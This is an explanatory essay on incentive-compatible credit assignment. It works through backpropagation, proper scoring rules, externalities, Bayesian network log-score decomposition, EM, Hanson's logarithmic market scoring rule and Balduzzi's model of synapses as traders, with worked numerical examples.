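# Incentive-compatible credit assignment: can scoring each component separately serve a global objective?

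## What is credit assignment, and what would an honest component report?

Credit assignment is the problem of turning feedback on a whole system into changes to its parts. A chess player who loses a game has one piece of feedback, the result, and perhaps forty moves that might explain it. When a neural network mislabels a photograph, its training procedure must determine from that one error which of the network's many adjustable numbers to change, and in which direction. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski finds the same structure in elections, criminal law and employee pay.

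Incentive-compatible credit assignment is a proposal to apply ideas from mechanism design to this problem. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that self-interested participants bring about a desired result. The aim is to split the whole system's score into one score per part, so that each part does best on its own score by representing its contribution faithfully. Even under such a split, a part that raises its own score improves the whole only if its gain outweighs any loss it causes on the other parts' scores.

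A component is any separately adjusted part of the system: a synapse (the connection between two neurons), a neuron, a layer, a module or an agent. The global objective, or global score, is the single quantity the designer uses to judge the whole system. A loss is the negative of such a score. A local score is the quantity that payment or training pushes one component to maximise.

### Credit in a two-layer network

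Suppose a small network estimates tomorrow's rainfall from a barometer reading $x$. The first weight, $w$, multiplies the reading to give the activity of a hidden unit between input and output, $h = wx$. The second weight, $v$, multiplies that activity to give the output, $y = vh$, which is the estimate in centimetres. Working networks have many units in each layer and pass each sum through a nonlinear function, but the logic is the same. With $x = 1$, $w = 0.5$ and $v = 2$, the estimate is 1 centimetre. If 1.5 centimetres fall, the error is 0.5. Let the global score be $G = -\tfrac{1}{2}(T - y)^2$, where $T$ is the measured rainfall. Here $G$ is −0.125.

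Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training such networks, computes the gradient of the global score, which is the rate at which the score would change if each weight alone moved slightly. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards. For the second weight, it multiplies the error by the activity that weight carried, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the first weight, it multiplies the error by $v$ to get an error signal of 1 at the hidden unit, then multiplies that by the reading $x$, which again gives 1. A small increase in $w$ therefore improves the estimate four times as fast as an equal increase in $v$. In a deeper network, the multiplication repeats layer by layer. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) describe the algorithm as assigning blame to a neuron by multiplying errors by all the weights on its outgoing connections and further downstream, in *Random synaptic feedback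 weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*.

The calculation for $w$ used $v$, a number stored at a different connection. This is not a problem in a computer, but it may be in a brain. Baldi and Sadowski (2015) illustrate the distances involved in *A Theory of Local Learning*. If a synapse were the size of a fist, the tennis racket it helps to control would be 1,000 miles away.

A local learning rule is an update that uses only signals available at the component, sometimes including one that the system broadcasts to every component. Baldi and Sadowski ask modellers to name the local variables before arguing about whether a rule is local. For a synapse, these are usually the activity of the sending neuron, the activity of the receiving neuron and the present weight. At the output layer, the target may count as well. Hebb's rule is local by this definition because it changes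 a weight in proportion to the product of the two activities. Backpropagation multiplies the sender's activity by the error signal at the receiver, so it is local only if that error signal counts as a local variable, and the system still needs a way to deliver it. Baldi and Sadowski argue that a deep network needs such a channel to learn complex input-output functions. Without one, no information about the targets reaches the earlier layers, even when the output layer has its targets.

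How brains assign credit remains unknown. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, describes dopamine as a possible broadcast error signal but doubts that such signals account for most credit assignment. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, looked for a more specific signal. They connected two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen, so that activity in one group turned the pattern towards a rewarded angle and activity in the other turned it away. In all six mice, the dendrites (input branches) of the helpful group were relatively more active while the error was shrinking, and those of the opposing group while it was growing. A broadcast error signal would have affected both groups alike. When the researchers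 activated inhibitory cells that abolished the difference between the groups, learning suffered. They leave open how far the dendritic activity teaches the synapses and how far it is only part of the ongoing computation.

### Paying for an honest forecast

Mechanism design's clearest results on honesty concern a single forecaster. A scoring rule is a formula that pays the forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome. In Wu's (2025) *Trustworthy AI*, the buyer first publishes the rule, then the forecaster reports, the outcome occurs, and the forecaster receives the score. A scoring rule is proper if reporting their true belief maximizes the forecaster's expected score, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, since every report earns the same.

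The two best-known strictly proper rules are the quadratic rule and the logarithmic rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the first to Brier in 1950 and the second to Good in 1952. They write both as penalties, as most recent work does, and reversing the sign turns them into rewards. For a reported chance of rain $p$, the quadratic reward is $-(1-p)^2$ if it rains and $-p^2$ if it does not. The logarithmic reward is $\ln p$ if it rains and $\ln(1-p)$ if it does not.

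Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7. The expected payment for each report is 0.7 times the payment if it rains plus 0.3 times the payment if it does not. The last column adds a linear rule that looks just as reasonable, with a payment of $p$ if it rains and $1-p$ if it does not.

| Reported chance | Brier | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.250 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
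| 0.6 | −0.220 | −0.632 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | −0.210 | −0.611 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | −0.220 | −0.639 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | −0.250 | −0.765 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | −0.300 | −∞ | 0.70 |

The forecaster does best by reporting 0.7 under the Brier and logarithmic rules, but by claiming certainty under the linear rule. These results do not depend on the choice of 0.7. For a belief $q$ and a report $p$, the expected Brier score equals $-(p-q)^2 - q(1-q)$. The first term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only at $p = q$. The second is the loss from the forecaster's own uncertainty, which no report can avoid. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, relies on the same result. For the logarithmic rule, the slope of the expected score is $q/p - (1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p = q$.

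Small changes to a formula can destroy this property. The logarithmic score is minus infinity when an event happens that the forecaster gave no chance, so a programmer may treat every probability below 0.001 as 0.001. *AlphaBet* (2026), which uses scoring rules as rewards for training language models to forecast, proves that the modified rule is no longer proper. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.0005 chance now does better to report zero, because the score is the same if the event happens and slightly higher if it doesn't.

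This also applies to forecasters without motives. Wu notes that a proper scoring rule also works as a training loss, and that an algorithm optimising the expected score will find the best available predictor if its class of models contains that predictor. Calling a trained component "honest" means only that its output matches the quantity it stands for.

### Honesty among several participants

A scheme for several participants is incentive compatible if honest reporting is each one's best choice. Economists distinguish two strengths of the property. Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility means that honesty is best whatever the others report. Equilibrium incentive compatibility means that honesty is best for each participant given that the others are honest. In symbols, let $t_i$ be participant $i$'s honest report, $r_i$ any other report, and $u_i$ the payment, with $r_{-i}$ and $t_{-i}$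 for the actual and honest reports of everyone else. The dominant-strategy condition is

$$u_i(t_i, r_{-i}) \ge u_i(r_i, r_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } r_i \text{ and every } r_{-i}.$$

Under the equilibrium condition, the inequality needs to hold only where $r_{-i} = t_{-i}$, and only on average when participants are unsure what the others know.

If a buyer pays two forecasters by Brier score against the actual weather, honesty is a dominant strategy for each, because neither one's report affects the other's payment. Now suppose nobody records the weather. The buyer asks two observers whether it rained and pays each 1 if their answers match and 0 if they differ. Both saw the same sky, so each does best by answering honestly if the other does. But if one observer always says yes, the other also does best by always saying yes.

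The weaker property is a limitation for learning systems. Components usually start from arbitrary settings and change together, so the condition "given that the others are honest" fails at the start of training. An equilibrium guarantee describes a point where training could settle, but doesn't ensure that training will reach it.

### The externality

Even full honesty leaves open whether the system as a whole improves. Suppose that the global score is a sum of local scores, $G = g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n$, and write $\theta_i$ for the adjustable parameters of component $i$. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

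$$\nabla_{\theta_i} G \;=\; \nabla_{\theta_i} g_i \;+\; \sum_{k \neq i} \nabla_{\theta_i} g_k .$$

The left side is the effect of component $i$ on the global score. The first term on the right is its effect on its own local score, and the remaining sum is its effect on the other components' local scores. That sum is exactly what a component leaves out when it follows its own local score. Economists call such an effect an externality; the usual example is factory smoke that dirties a neighbour's laundry. The identity holds for every differentiable split, including useless ones, so it does not show that any particular scheme works.

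The rainfall network gives an example of this omission. Add a running cost to the global score, and let the hidden unit's local score be that cost, $g_1 = -0.2h^2$. The output's local score is the accuracy term from before, $g_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}(T-y)^2$. The slope of the hidden unit's local score in $w$ is −0.2, so that score improves as $w$ falls. The externality is +1, the same number backpropagation computed for $w$, and can be read as a price for the hidden unit's effect on the output. The global slope is the sum, +0.8. Cutting $w$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the hidden unit's local score from −0.050 to −0.032 but lowers the global score from −0.175 to −0.277. If only 0.9 centimetres of rain had fallen, the externality would have been −0.2, and a small step that improved the local score would also have improved the global score.

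So a local score is safe to follow when the externality is zero or does not reverse the direction. With several parameters the condition needs a little more care. Write $E_i$ for the externality. A small step of size $\eta$ along the component's own gradient changes the global score by approximately

$$\eta \left( \lVert \nabla_{\theta_i} g_i \rVert^2 + \nabla_{\theta_i} g_i \cdot E_i \right).$$

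The step helps as long as the bracket is positive, so the externality can reinforce the component's own gradient, be perpendicular to it, or oppose it weakly. This test covers only small steps from one setting of the network. Alignment of a local score is a stronger property, which requires that any change by a component that raises its local score also raises the global score.

The externality remains even when a score is written as a sum. Balduzzi (2014), in *Cortical prediction markets*, models synapses as traders and splits a neuron's score into one payment per synapse. Each payment depends on whether the neuron fires, which depends on all of its weights together, so a change at one synapse can alter the payments to the others. Balduzzi says that it is not enough for neurons to optimise locally.

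### Three meanings of "report"

A component might report a probability, its own value to the system, or an output that other components use. Each kind of report needs a different guarantee, and it is easy to prove one guarantee and then claim another.

A strictly proper scoring rule guarantees honest reporting of a probability, provided the outcome eventually becomes known. The same approach extends to expected values, such as the average reward that follows when two neurons fire together. Balduzzi's synaptic weights represent expected values of this kind. He thinks "truthful reporting" is the wrong phrase for neurons and uses "faithful encoding" instead, meaning that a weight equals a fixed function of the expected utility it represents.

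A component's own value is harder to check. A natural measure is its marginal contribution, which is the global score with the component minus the global score without it, or with a fixed default in its place. In the original rainfall network, without the running cost, silencing the hidden unit makes the estimate zero and lowers the score from −0.125 to −1.125, so the unit's marginal contribution is 1. No single run of the network produces both scores. Demski makes a related point about learning in general: the observed outcome shows how to correct a prediction, but feedback on an action covers only what the system did, not the alternatives. A guarantee about value therefore needs either a trustworthy estimate of the score in the missing run or a reward rule under which a component gains nothing by exaggerating. Balduzzi estimates a neuron's usefulness as roughly the sum of its outgoing weights,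 which is accurate only to the extent that those weights encode its usefulness.

An output that other components use may not be a claim. The hidden unit's activity of 0.5 is neither true nor false, and no later fact exists to score it against. The output is good if the rest of the network performs well with it, so its score needs to be aligned with the network's objective rather than proper. A network could perform badly even if every component made honest forecasts, because the forecasts could be about things that are of no use to the other components.

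## When does a global score split into local scores that reward honesty?

Honest components are most clearly useful when the system's only task is to state a probability that is the product of the components' forecasts. A Bayesian network is such a system. It represents a set of variables as a diagram without loops, with arrows running from each variable to the variables that depend directly on it. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. Each variable has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of its parents.

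*A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (2020) uses credit-card fraud as an example. The five variables are whether a purchase is fraudulent ($f$), whether the card bought gas ($g$) or jewelry ($j$) in the last 24 hours, and the age ($a$) and sex ($s$) of the cardholder. In this model fraud affects both kinds of purchase, while age and sex affect only jewelry. The probability of a complete record is

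$$p(f,a,s,g,j) = p(f)\,p(a)\,p(s)\,p(g \mid f)\,p(j \mid f,a,s).$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For any Bayesian network with variables $x_1, \dots, x_n$, parents $\mathrm{pa}_i$ and parameters $\theta_i$ for each component,

$$\log p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i, \theta_i).$$

The left side is the logarithmic score of the whole network. Each term on the right is the logarithmic score of one component for one conditional forecast. A designer can therefore reward each component with its own term, and the rewards add up exactly to the global score.

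### A network that forecasts wet grass

Suppose a network forecasts rain and wet grass. It rains on 30% of days. The grass gets wet on 90% of rainy days and, because of dew, on 20% of dry days. One component reports the chance of rain, another the chance of wet grass if it rains, and a third the chance of wet grass if it stays dry. Each grass component earns a score only on days when its condition holds.

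Now let the component for rainy days report 0.7 instead of 0.9. On a rainy day, its expected loss from the misreport is

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.3} = 0.116 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of a score that uses natural logarithms. Rain falls on three days in ten, so the average loss is 0.035 nats a day. The global score falls by the same amount, and the other components' scores stay as they were.

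| Component | Honest report | Average score, all honest | Average score, one reports 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.3 | −0.6109 | −0.6109 |
| Wet grass if it rains | 0.9 | −0.0975 | −0.1324 |
| Wet grass if it stays dry | 0.2 | −0.3503 | −0.3503 |
| Whole network | | −1.0587 | −1.0936 |

The externality here is zero because no other component's term contains the number that changed. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, because the grass component's payment depends on whether it actually rained, not on the rain component's report. *The Bayesian Structural EM Algorithm* (2013) describes the same independence for changes to a network's design. With complete data, a local change affects the score by the same amount even after a change to an unrelated part.

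Each component can also learn locally. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013) shows that, for a fixed diagram, the reports that maximise the log score of a data set are the frequencies in the data. If 30 of 100 days were rainy and the grass was wet on 27 of those, the best report for rainy days is 27/30, or 0.9. The component needs only these two counts and no error signal from elsewhere in the network. In the Bayesian version, it starts with imaginary counts that represent prior knowledge and adds the real ones. With prior counts of two rainy days with wet grass and two with dry grass, the report would be 29/34, or about 0.85.

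### Five conditions

The garden network meets five conditions:

1. Someone observes the outcome of every forecast, including the event it is conditional on.
2. Each component has its own parameters.
3. The reports do not change the outcomes.
4. Each component's payment follows a strictly proper scoring rule.
5. The global score is the sum of the payments.

The literature on Bayesian networks usually states the first two as formal assumptions. *Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013) calls them complete databases and parameter independence. In a Bayesian analysis, parameter independence also means that evidence about one parameter doesn't change beliefs about another. That would fail for two rain gauges from the same faulty batch, since an error in one would make an error in the other more likely. *Learning Dynamic Bayesian Networks from Data* (2024) makes a similar assumption for variables that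 change over time, which lets it fit each variable's transition parameters separately.

Shared parameters undo the separation even when every outcome is recorded. Suppose the garden network uses the same probability of wet grass on rainy and dry days. The best value for the global score is the overall frequency of wet grass, 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. At that value, raising the number would improve the rainy-day term at a rate of 0.608 and worsen the dry-day term at the same rate, so the externality exactly cancels the local slope. The shared forecast is honest for neither kind of day and loses 0.229 nats a day compared with two separate forecasts. The learner can still calculate it simply by pooling the counts, but the components no longer have separate scores to optimize. In a neural network, the same conflict can arise wherever several outputs depend on the same hidden units.

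Local scores can also fail to reward honesty if reports change outcomes. If the gardener turns on the sprinkler whenever the forecast for wet grass is high, a component can raise its score by choosing a forecast that makes the grass easier to predict.

If the local rule isn't proper, the component misreports even though nothing else is wrong. Under the linear rule, for example, a component with a belief of 0.9 maximizes its expected score by reporting 1. The global log score is then minus infinity on the 3% of days when it rains and the grass stays dry.

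Using a different strictly proper rule for the local payments causes a subtler problem. Under the Brier rule, the component's score still peaks at 0.9, so a component that can reach its honest report will help the network. But moving its report from 0.79 to 1 raises its expected Brier score, since 1 is closer to 0.9, while exposing the network to the same infinite loss. Strict properness determines where the local score peaks, but it does not align the local score with the global one.

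### When nobody records the rain

Now suppose that the only data are whether the grass was wet each morning. Rain has become a hidden variable, meaning one that nobody ever observes. Let $a$ be the reported chance of rain, $b$ the reported chance of wet grass if it rains, and $c$ the reported chance if it stays dry. On a wet morning, the global score is

$$\log\left[\,ab + (1-a)c\,\right].$$

The logarithm of a sum does not split into one term per component. Its slope in $a$ is $(b-c)/(ab+(1-a)c)$, so whether the rain report should rise or fall depends on the other two reports. It should rise if $b$ is larger than $c$, because wet grass is then evidence for rain, and fall if $b$ is smaller.

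The hidden variable prevents separate scoring only for the terms that involve it. A bank that never learns which purchases were fraudulent cannot separately score the forecasts of fraud, gas and jewelry, but it can still score the forecasts of age and sex on their own.

The global score also stops rewarding honesty about the rain. It depends on the three reports only through the overall chance of wet grass, which is 0.41 when they are honest (0.3, 0.9 and 0.2). Reports of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9, which swap the roles of rain and dry weather, also give 0.41. If both grass reports are 0.41, any rain report gives the same result. Demski points out in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that an outcome shows how to correct a prediction. That now holds for the network's forecast of wet grass, but not for the three forecasts used to compute it.

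The usual remedy is to supply a probability distribution $q$ over the hidden variable. Here, that means a chance that it rained before each particular morning. Write $x$ for the observed variables and $z$ for the hidden one. Multiplying and dividing by $q(z)$ gives

$$\log p(x) = \log \sum_z q(z)\,\frac{p(x,z)}{q(z)} \;\ge\; \sum_z q(z) \log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z)} = \sum_z q(z)\log p(x,z) + H(q).$$

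The inequality holds because the logarithm curves downwards, so the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. The last term, $H(q) = -\sum_z q(z)\log q(z)$, is the entropy of $q$, a measure of its uncertainty that does not depend on the components' reports. The right side is the variational lower bound on the global score. Since $p(x,z)$ is the probability of a complete record, its logarithm splits as before. On a wet morning to which $q$ assigns a chance $r$ of rain, the bound is

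$$r\log a + (1-r)\log(1-a) + r\log b + (1-r)\log c + H(q).$$

Each report now appears only in its own component's terms.

The gap between the global score and the bound is $\sum_z q(z)\log\left[q(z)/p(z \mid x)\right]$, which is zero only when $q$ equals the posterior, the probability of the hidden variable given the data and the current reports. With current reports of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, the chance of rain and wet grass together is 0.21 and the overall chance of wet grass is 0.35, so the posterior chance of rain on a wet morning is 0.21/0.35 = 0.6. The bound equals the global score of −1.050 at $r = 0.6$ and falls to −1.070 at $r = 0.5$.

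Choosing $r$ is the credit-assignment step. A value of 0.6 assigns 60% of the wet morning to the component for rainy days and 40% to the component for dry ones. With $r$ fixed at 0.6, the slope of the rainy-day component's local score with respect to its report is 0.6/0.7, or 0.857. The global score has the same slope with respect to that report, 0.3/0.35. The local score gives the right direction only because $r$ carries information about the other components, and no component can compute $r$ from its own report. A designer also couldn't let the grass components choose their own shares, because a log score is never positive and each component would do best with a share of zero.

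The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between the two tasks. The expectation step computes the posterior and uses it to fill in expected counts. The maximisation step treats those counts as real and updates each component separately. Neal and Hinton (1998), in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, show that both steps maximise the same function, which resembles negative free energy in physics. The expectation step adjusts the distribution over hidden variables, and the maximisation step adjusts the model's parameters. This justifies a version that recalculates the distribution for only one hidden variable at a time, which converged faster in their experiment on fitting a mixture of distributions.

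EM can improve the global score without necessarily making the components honest. For example, say the grass was wet on 41 of 100 mornings, and the initial reports are 0.3 for rain, 0.7 for wet grass when it rains and 0.2 for wet grass when it doesn't. The posterior chance of rain is then 0.6 on a wet morning and 0.138 on a dry one. The expected number of rainy days is 41 × 0.6 + 59 × 0.138, or about 32.8, of which 24.6 had wet grass. After one round, the reports are about 0.328, 0.751 and 0.244. Together they give wet grass a probability of exactly 0.41, which is the best possible forecast from these data, so further rounds change nothing. Yet all three reports differ from the true frequencies of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2, because the local scores rewarded agreement with credit shares that came from the components' initial reports.

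More observed variables could help pin down the hidden one, but the expectation step can then require much more computation. According to the tutorial, exact and approximate inference in an arbitrary Bayesian network with discrete variables are both NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. EM guarantees only a local maximum under certain regularity conditions. The bound makes the parameter updates local by moving the shared computation into the calculation of $q$.

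### When an honest forecast makes the average worse

Honesty can hurt the system if the global score is not the sum of the local scores, even when every outcome is recorded and every local rule is strictly proper. Suppose two components forecast the same event, which has a true chance of 0.8. The system publishes the average of their reports, and the global score is the log score of that average. One component is faulty and always reports 0.7. The other correctly believes that the chance is 0.8.

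If the working component reports 0.8, the average is 0.75 and the system loses 0.007 nats compared with a perfect forecast. If it reports 0.9, the average is exactly right, but its own log score falls by 0.044 nats. The component will therefore report its belief if it is rewarded by its own score, but exaggerate if it is rewarded by the global score. At the honest report, the slope of the global score is 0.133, so a slightly higher report would help the system, but the slope of the component's own score is zero, which gives it no incentive to raise its report.

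If neither component were faulty, both could report 0.8, and neither could improve the average by changing its report alone. Honesty would then be an equilibrium under the global score but not a dominant strategy. Any other pair of reports that averages 0.8, such as 0.7 and 0.9, would also be an equilibrium.

In a comment below *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski replied to a reader who had described a formula for crediting individual voters with the result of an election. He asked whether such a formula encourages honesty, and separately whether it encourages "strategically correcting things toward the best collective outcome (even if dishonestly)". He called these difficult problems and did not offer a solution there. In the averaging example, whether a dishonest correction helps depends on what else uses the component's report. A report of 0.9 improves this average but misleads any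 other part of the system that treats it as a probability. A designer who knows about the fault can avoid the conflict by giving the faulty component no weight, which makes the honest report the most useful one too.

### Why the logarithmic rule suits conditional forecasts

The result for the garden network also depended on the choice of global score. If the designer instead applies the Brier rule to the network's probabilities for all four combinations of rain and grass, the rule is still strictly proper for the network as a whole, but the grass component's best report depends on the rain component's report. If the rain component correctly reports 0.3, the best report for wet grass after rain is 0.9. If it wrongly reports 0.6, the best report is 0.7, because the Brier rule scores the joint probabilities and the grass component can partly compensate for the error. Honesty was a dominant strategy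 under the logarithmic score, but under this score it is only an equilibrium.

In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) proves a related result about betting. In a market scoring rule, all traders share one current set of probabilities. Anyone who changes them receives the score of the new report and pays the score of the old one. Suppose the garden market stands at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, and a trader believes that the chance of wet grass after rain is 0.9. Under the logarithmic rule, the trader can move that estimate from 0.7 to 0.9 with a bet that gains 0.251 if the grass is wet after rain, loses 1.099 if it isn't, and pays nothing if it doesn't rain. If the trader is right and the chance of rain is 0.3, the expected gain is 0.035, the same amount the misreporting component lost.

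Hanson's first theorem shows that, under the logarithmic rule, any bet on an event $A$ given an event $B$ leaves the probability of $B$ unchanged. For every other event $C$, the bet also preserves the probability of $C$ given both $A$ and $B$, given $B$ without $A$, and given that $B$ does not happen. The overall probability of $C$ can still change. In the garden example, the overall chance of wet grass rises from 0.35 to 0.41, as it should when the estimate for rainy days rises.

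The second theorem is the converse, that when there are at least three possible outcomes, only the logarithmic rule ensures that bets on $A$ given $B$ always leave the probability of $B$ unchanged. Under the Brier rule, if the same trader moves the chance of wet grass after rain to 0.9 with a bet that pays nothing on dry days, the market's chance of rain falls from 0.300 to about 0.271. Its chance of wet grass on dry days rises from 0.200 to about 0.212. The trader took no risk on either question and may know nothing about them.

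This matters when different people or components specialise in different questions. Hanson gives the example of rain on three successive days. Suppose the market's prices imply that Wednesday's rain is independent of Monday's once Tuesday's weather is known. A bet on rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday preserves that independence and does not change the probability of rain on Monday. Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018) describe later markets that use automated market makers to accept conditional forecasts of this kind.

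The theorems are about changes to one shared report, so they do not imply that other proper rules make separate forecasters dishonest. A designer who gives the grass component a Brier score only on rainy days will still get an honest report of 0.9. The logarithmic rule does not make the calculations local either. Hanson notes that updating the prices in a market over many combinations of events can be intractable in the worst case, even when the bet concerns only two of the events.

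## Can synapses and neurons be modelled as traders paid by scoring rules?

Balduzzi models a neuron as a prediction market in which the synapses trade, and the cortex (the brain's outer layer) as a larger market in which the neurons trade. He proves a theorem about what the synaptic weights encode in the smaller market. His model of the larger market uses those weights to measure how useful each neuron is to the others.

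### A neuron's reward

In the model, time runs in discrete steps, and at each step a neuron either fires or stays silent. Input $x_i$ is 1 if the $i$th sending neuron fires and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the weight of the synapse that carries it. The neuron fires if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Write $f = 1$ when it fires and $f = 0$ when it doesn't. Its reward is

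$$R = \mu(x)\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i - \tau\Big) f.$$

The first factor, $\mu$, is the utility of the situation, which might be 1 if a reward follows and −1 if a punishment does. The second factor is the margin by which the input exceeds the threshold. The third makes the reward zero whenever the neuron is silent. If the inputs add up to 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3, the reward is 0.2 when the utility is 1 and −0.2 when it is −1.

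The modeller chooses the utility. One of Balduzzi's options is a constant 1, which favours inputs that are frequent and contain many spikes. Another is whether the neuron also fired at the previous step, which favours stable patterns. A third is a broadcast chemical signal such as dopamine. The formula does not ensure that the chosen utility is good for the animal.

Balduzzi and Besserve (2012), in *Towards a learning-theoretic analysis of spike-timing dependent plasticity*, derived this reward from two standard models in neuroscience rather than designing it to encourage honesty. One model describes how a neuron's voltage rises with each incoming spike and then decays. The other, spike-timing dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse if its input spike comes just before the neuron's own spike and weakens it if the input comes just after. When the time constants in both models shrink towards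 zero, the neuron becomes a simple threshold unit, and the learning rule strengthens every synapse whose input was on when the neuron fired. They show that this rule performs gradient ascent on the reward above with $\mu = 1$.

With a constant positive utility, the weights can only grow. Balduzzi notes that this runaway strengthening leads to epileptic seizures in the models, so he subtracts a penalty $A(w)$ that rises with the weights. Balduzzi and Besserve had instead capped the total weight, which also limits how often the neuron fires. If the inputs are independent and each is on with probability $p$, the neuron fires with probability at most $p\,(W/\tau)^2$, where $W$ is the total weight and $\tau$ is the threshold. With $p = 0.05$ and $W = 2\tau$, it fires at most 20% of the time.

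### Three costs and what the weights encode

The neuron's score is its expected reward minus the cost. Following the slope of this score gives an update for each synapse:

$$\Delta w_i \propto \mu(x)\,x_i f - \frac{\partial A}{\partial w_i}.$$

The first term is zero unless the input and the neuron fire together. If the utility is a broadcast signal, everything in the update is available at the synapse, so the learning rule is local.

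Let $v_i = \mathbb{E}[\mu(x)\,x_i f]$ be the average of that first term. A weight stops changing when $v_i$ equals the slope of the cost. Balduzzi considers three costs, each with a constant $\eta$. A larger $\eta$ lowers the cost of a given weight. The last two columns give the resulting weights for $\eta = 2$.

| Cost | Formula | Weight at rest | $v = 0.25$ | $v = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | $\frac{1}{2\eta}\sum w_i^2$ | $\eta v_i$ | 0.50 | 1.50 |
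| Entropy | $\frac{1}{\eta}\sum w_i \log w_i$ | $e^{\eta v_i - 1}$ | 0.61 | 1.65 |
| Absolute, with $0 \le w_i \le 1$ | $\frac{1}{\eta}\sum \lvert w_i\rvert$ | 1 if $\eta v_i > 1$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

The third column gives the functions that define faithful encoding in Balduzzi's model. The squared cost permits negative weights, which represent inhibitory synapses. The entropy cost gives weights that can serve as a probability distribution, and Balduzzi connects it with Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. The absolute cost matches the saturated synapses in some neurophysiological models, but it discards most of the information, because a weight of 1 shows only that the expected utility exceeds $1/\eta$.

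Even under the squared cost, the weight combines how often the input and the neuron fire together with how good the outcome is when they do. This is because the average $v_i$ runs over all time steps, including those when the two don't fire together. A synapse that takes part in firing on 10% of steps, with utility 1 each time, has $v = 0.1$, and so does one that takes part on 50% of steps with utility 0.2. The weight therefore can't be used to tell how good the outcome typically is when both neurons fire.

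### One payment per synapse

Balduzzi next splits the neuron's score into payments. In the market version, a synapse invests its share of the cost and in return holds $w_i$ units of a security, which is the sending neuron's spike. The spikes have no value by themselves. The neuron pools them, and if the pool exceeds the threshold, it fires and so makes a collective bid on the utility. The payment to synapse $i$ is

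$$S_i = \mathbb{E}\big[(w_i x_i - \tau)\,\mu(x) f\big] - A(w_i).$$

As printed, this formula charges every synapse the whole threshold. If a neuron has 100 synapses, together they pay the threshold 100 times, while the neuron's own score subtracts it only once. The synapses' payments add up to the neuron's score only if they split the threshold, for example by paying $\tau/100$ each. Splitting it doesn't affect the update rule, because each synapse's charge is constant as long as the neuron fires on the same inputs, but it changes how much a synapse gains or loses when the neuron begins to fire on a new input.

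The payments also differ from those in an actual prediction market. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010), which Balduzzi cites as an influence, describes Hanson's market scoring rules as shared among traders who act in sequence. Synapses instead hold their positions simultaneously, and each one's cost depends only on its own weight. One synapse's buying doesn't raise the price for others, so its position affects their payments only through whether the neuron fires.

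### What "proper" means when the neuron controls its own evidence

Without the factor $f$, the result would closely resemble an ordinary scoring rule. Let $u_i = \mathbb{E}[\mu(x)\,x_i]$, which depends on the inputs and the utility but not on the weights. Under the squared cost, the expected score becomes

$$-\frac{1}{2\eta}\sum_i (w_i - \eta u_i)^2 + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_i u_i^2 - \tau\,\mathbb{E}[\mu(x)].$$

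Each synapse has its own term, which peaks at $w_i = \eta u_i$ whatever the other weights are. The formula has the same structure as the expected Brier score. Balduzzi proves a version of this result for all three costs before he restores the factor $f$.

With $f$ restored, his Theorem 5 states that the neuron's scoring rule is proper for a pair of quantities, subject to an assumption about the firing threshold. These are the set of inputs on which the best-scoring neuron fires and the vector of weights that encode the expected utilities on that set. The first part holds by construction, because the set's definition already refers to the highest-scoring weights, so the second part is the more substantial claim.

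Learning may not find the highest score, so Corollary 6 extends the claim to any local maximum that the update rule reaches. If $G$ is the function from the table that turns an expected utility into a weight, then

$$\tilde w_i = G\big(\mathbb{E}[\mu(x)\,x_i f_{\tilde w}]\big),$$

where $f_{\tilde w}$ shows whether the neuron fires with these same weights $\tilde w$. The weights appear on both sides. A forecaster who reports a 70% chance of rain doesn't alter the chance of rain, but a neuron with different weights fires on different inputs and therefore has a different expected utility to encode. "Proper" here means that the weights agree with the utility the neuron receives, given when those weights make it fire.

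An invented example with one synapse shows how much this allows. The input is on half the time, the utility is always 1, the threshold is 0.3, $\eta$ is 2, and the cost is quadratic in the weight $w$. If $w$ is 0.3 or less, the neuron never fires and its score is $-w^2/4$. Above 0.3, it fires whenever the input is on and scores $0.5(w - 0.3) - w^2/4$.

| Weight | Fires? | Score | Next update |
|---|---|---|---|
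| 0.0 | no | 0.000 | none |
| 0.2 | no | −0.010 | down |
| 0.4 | yes | 0.010 | up |
| 0.7 | yes | 0.078 | up |
| 1.0 | yes | 0.100 | none |
| 1.2 | yes | 0.090 | down |

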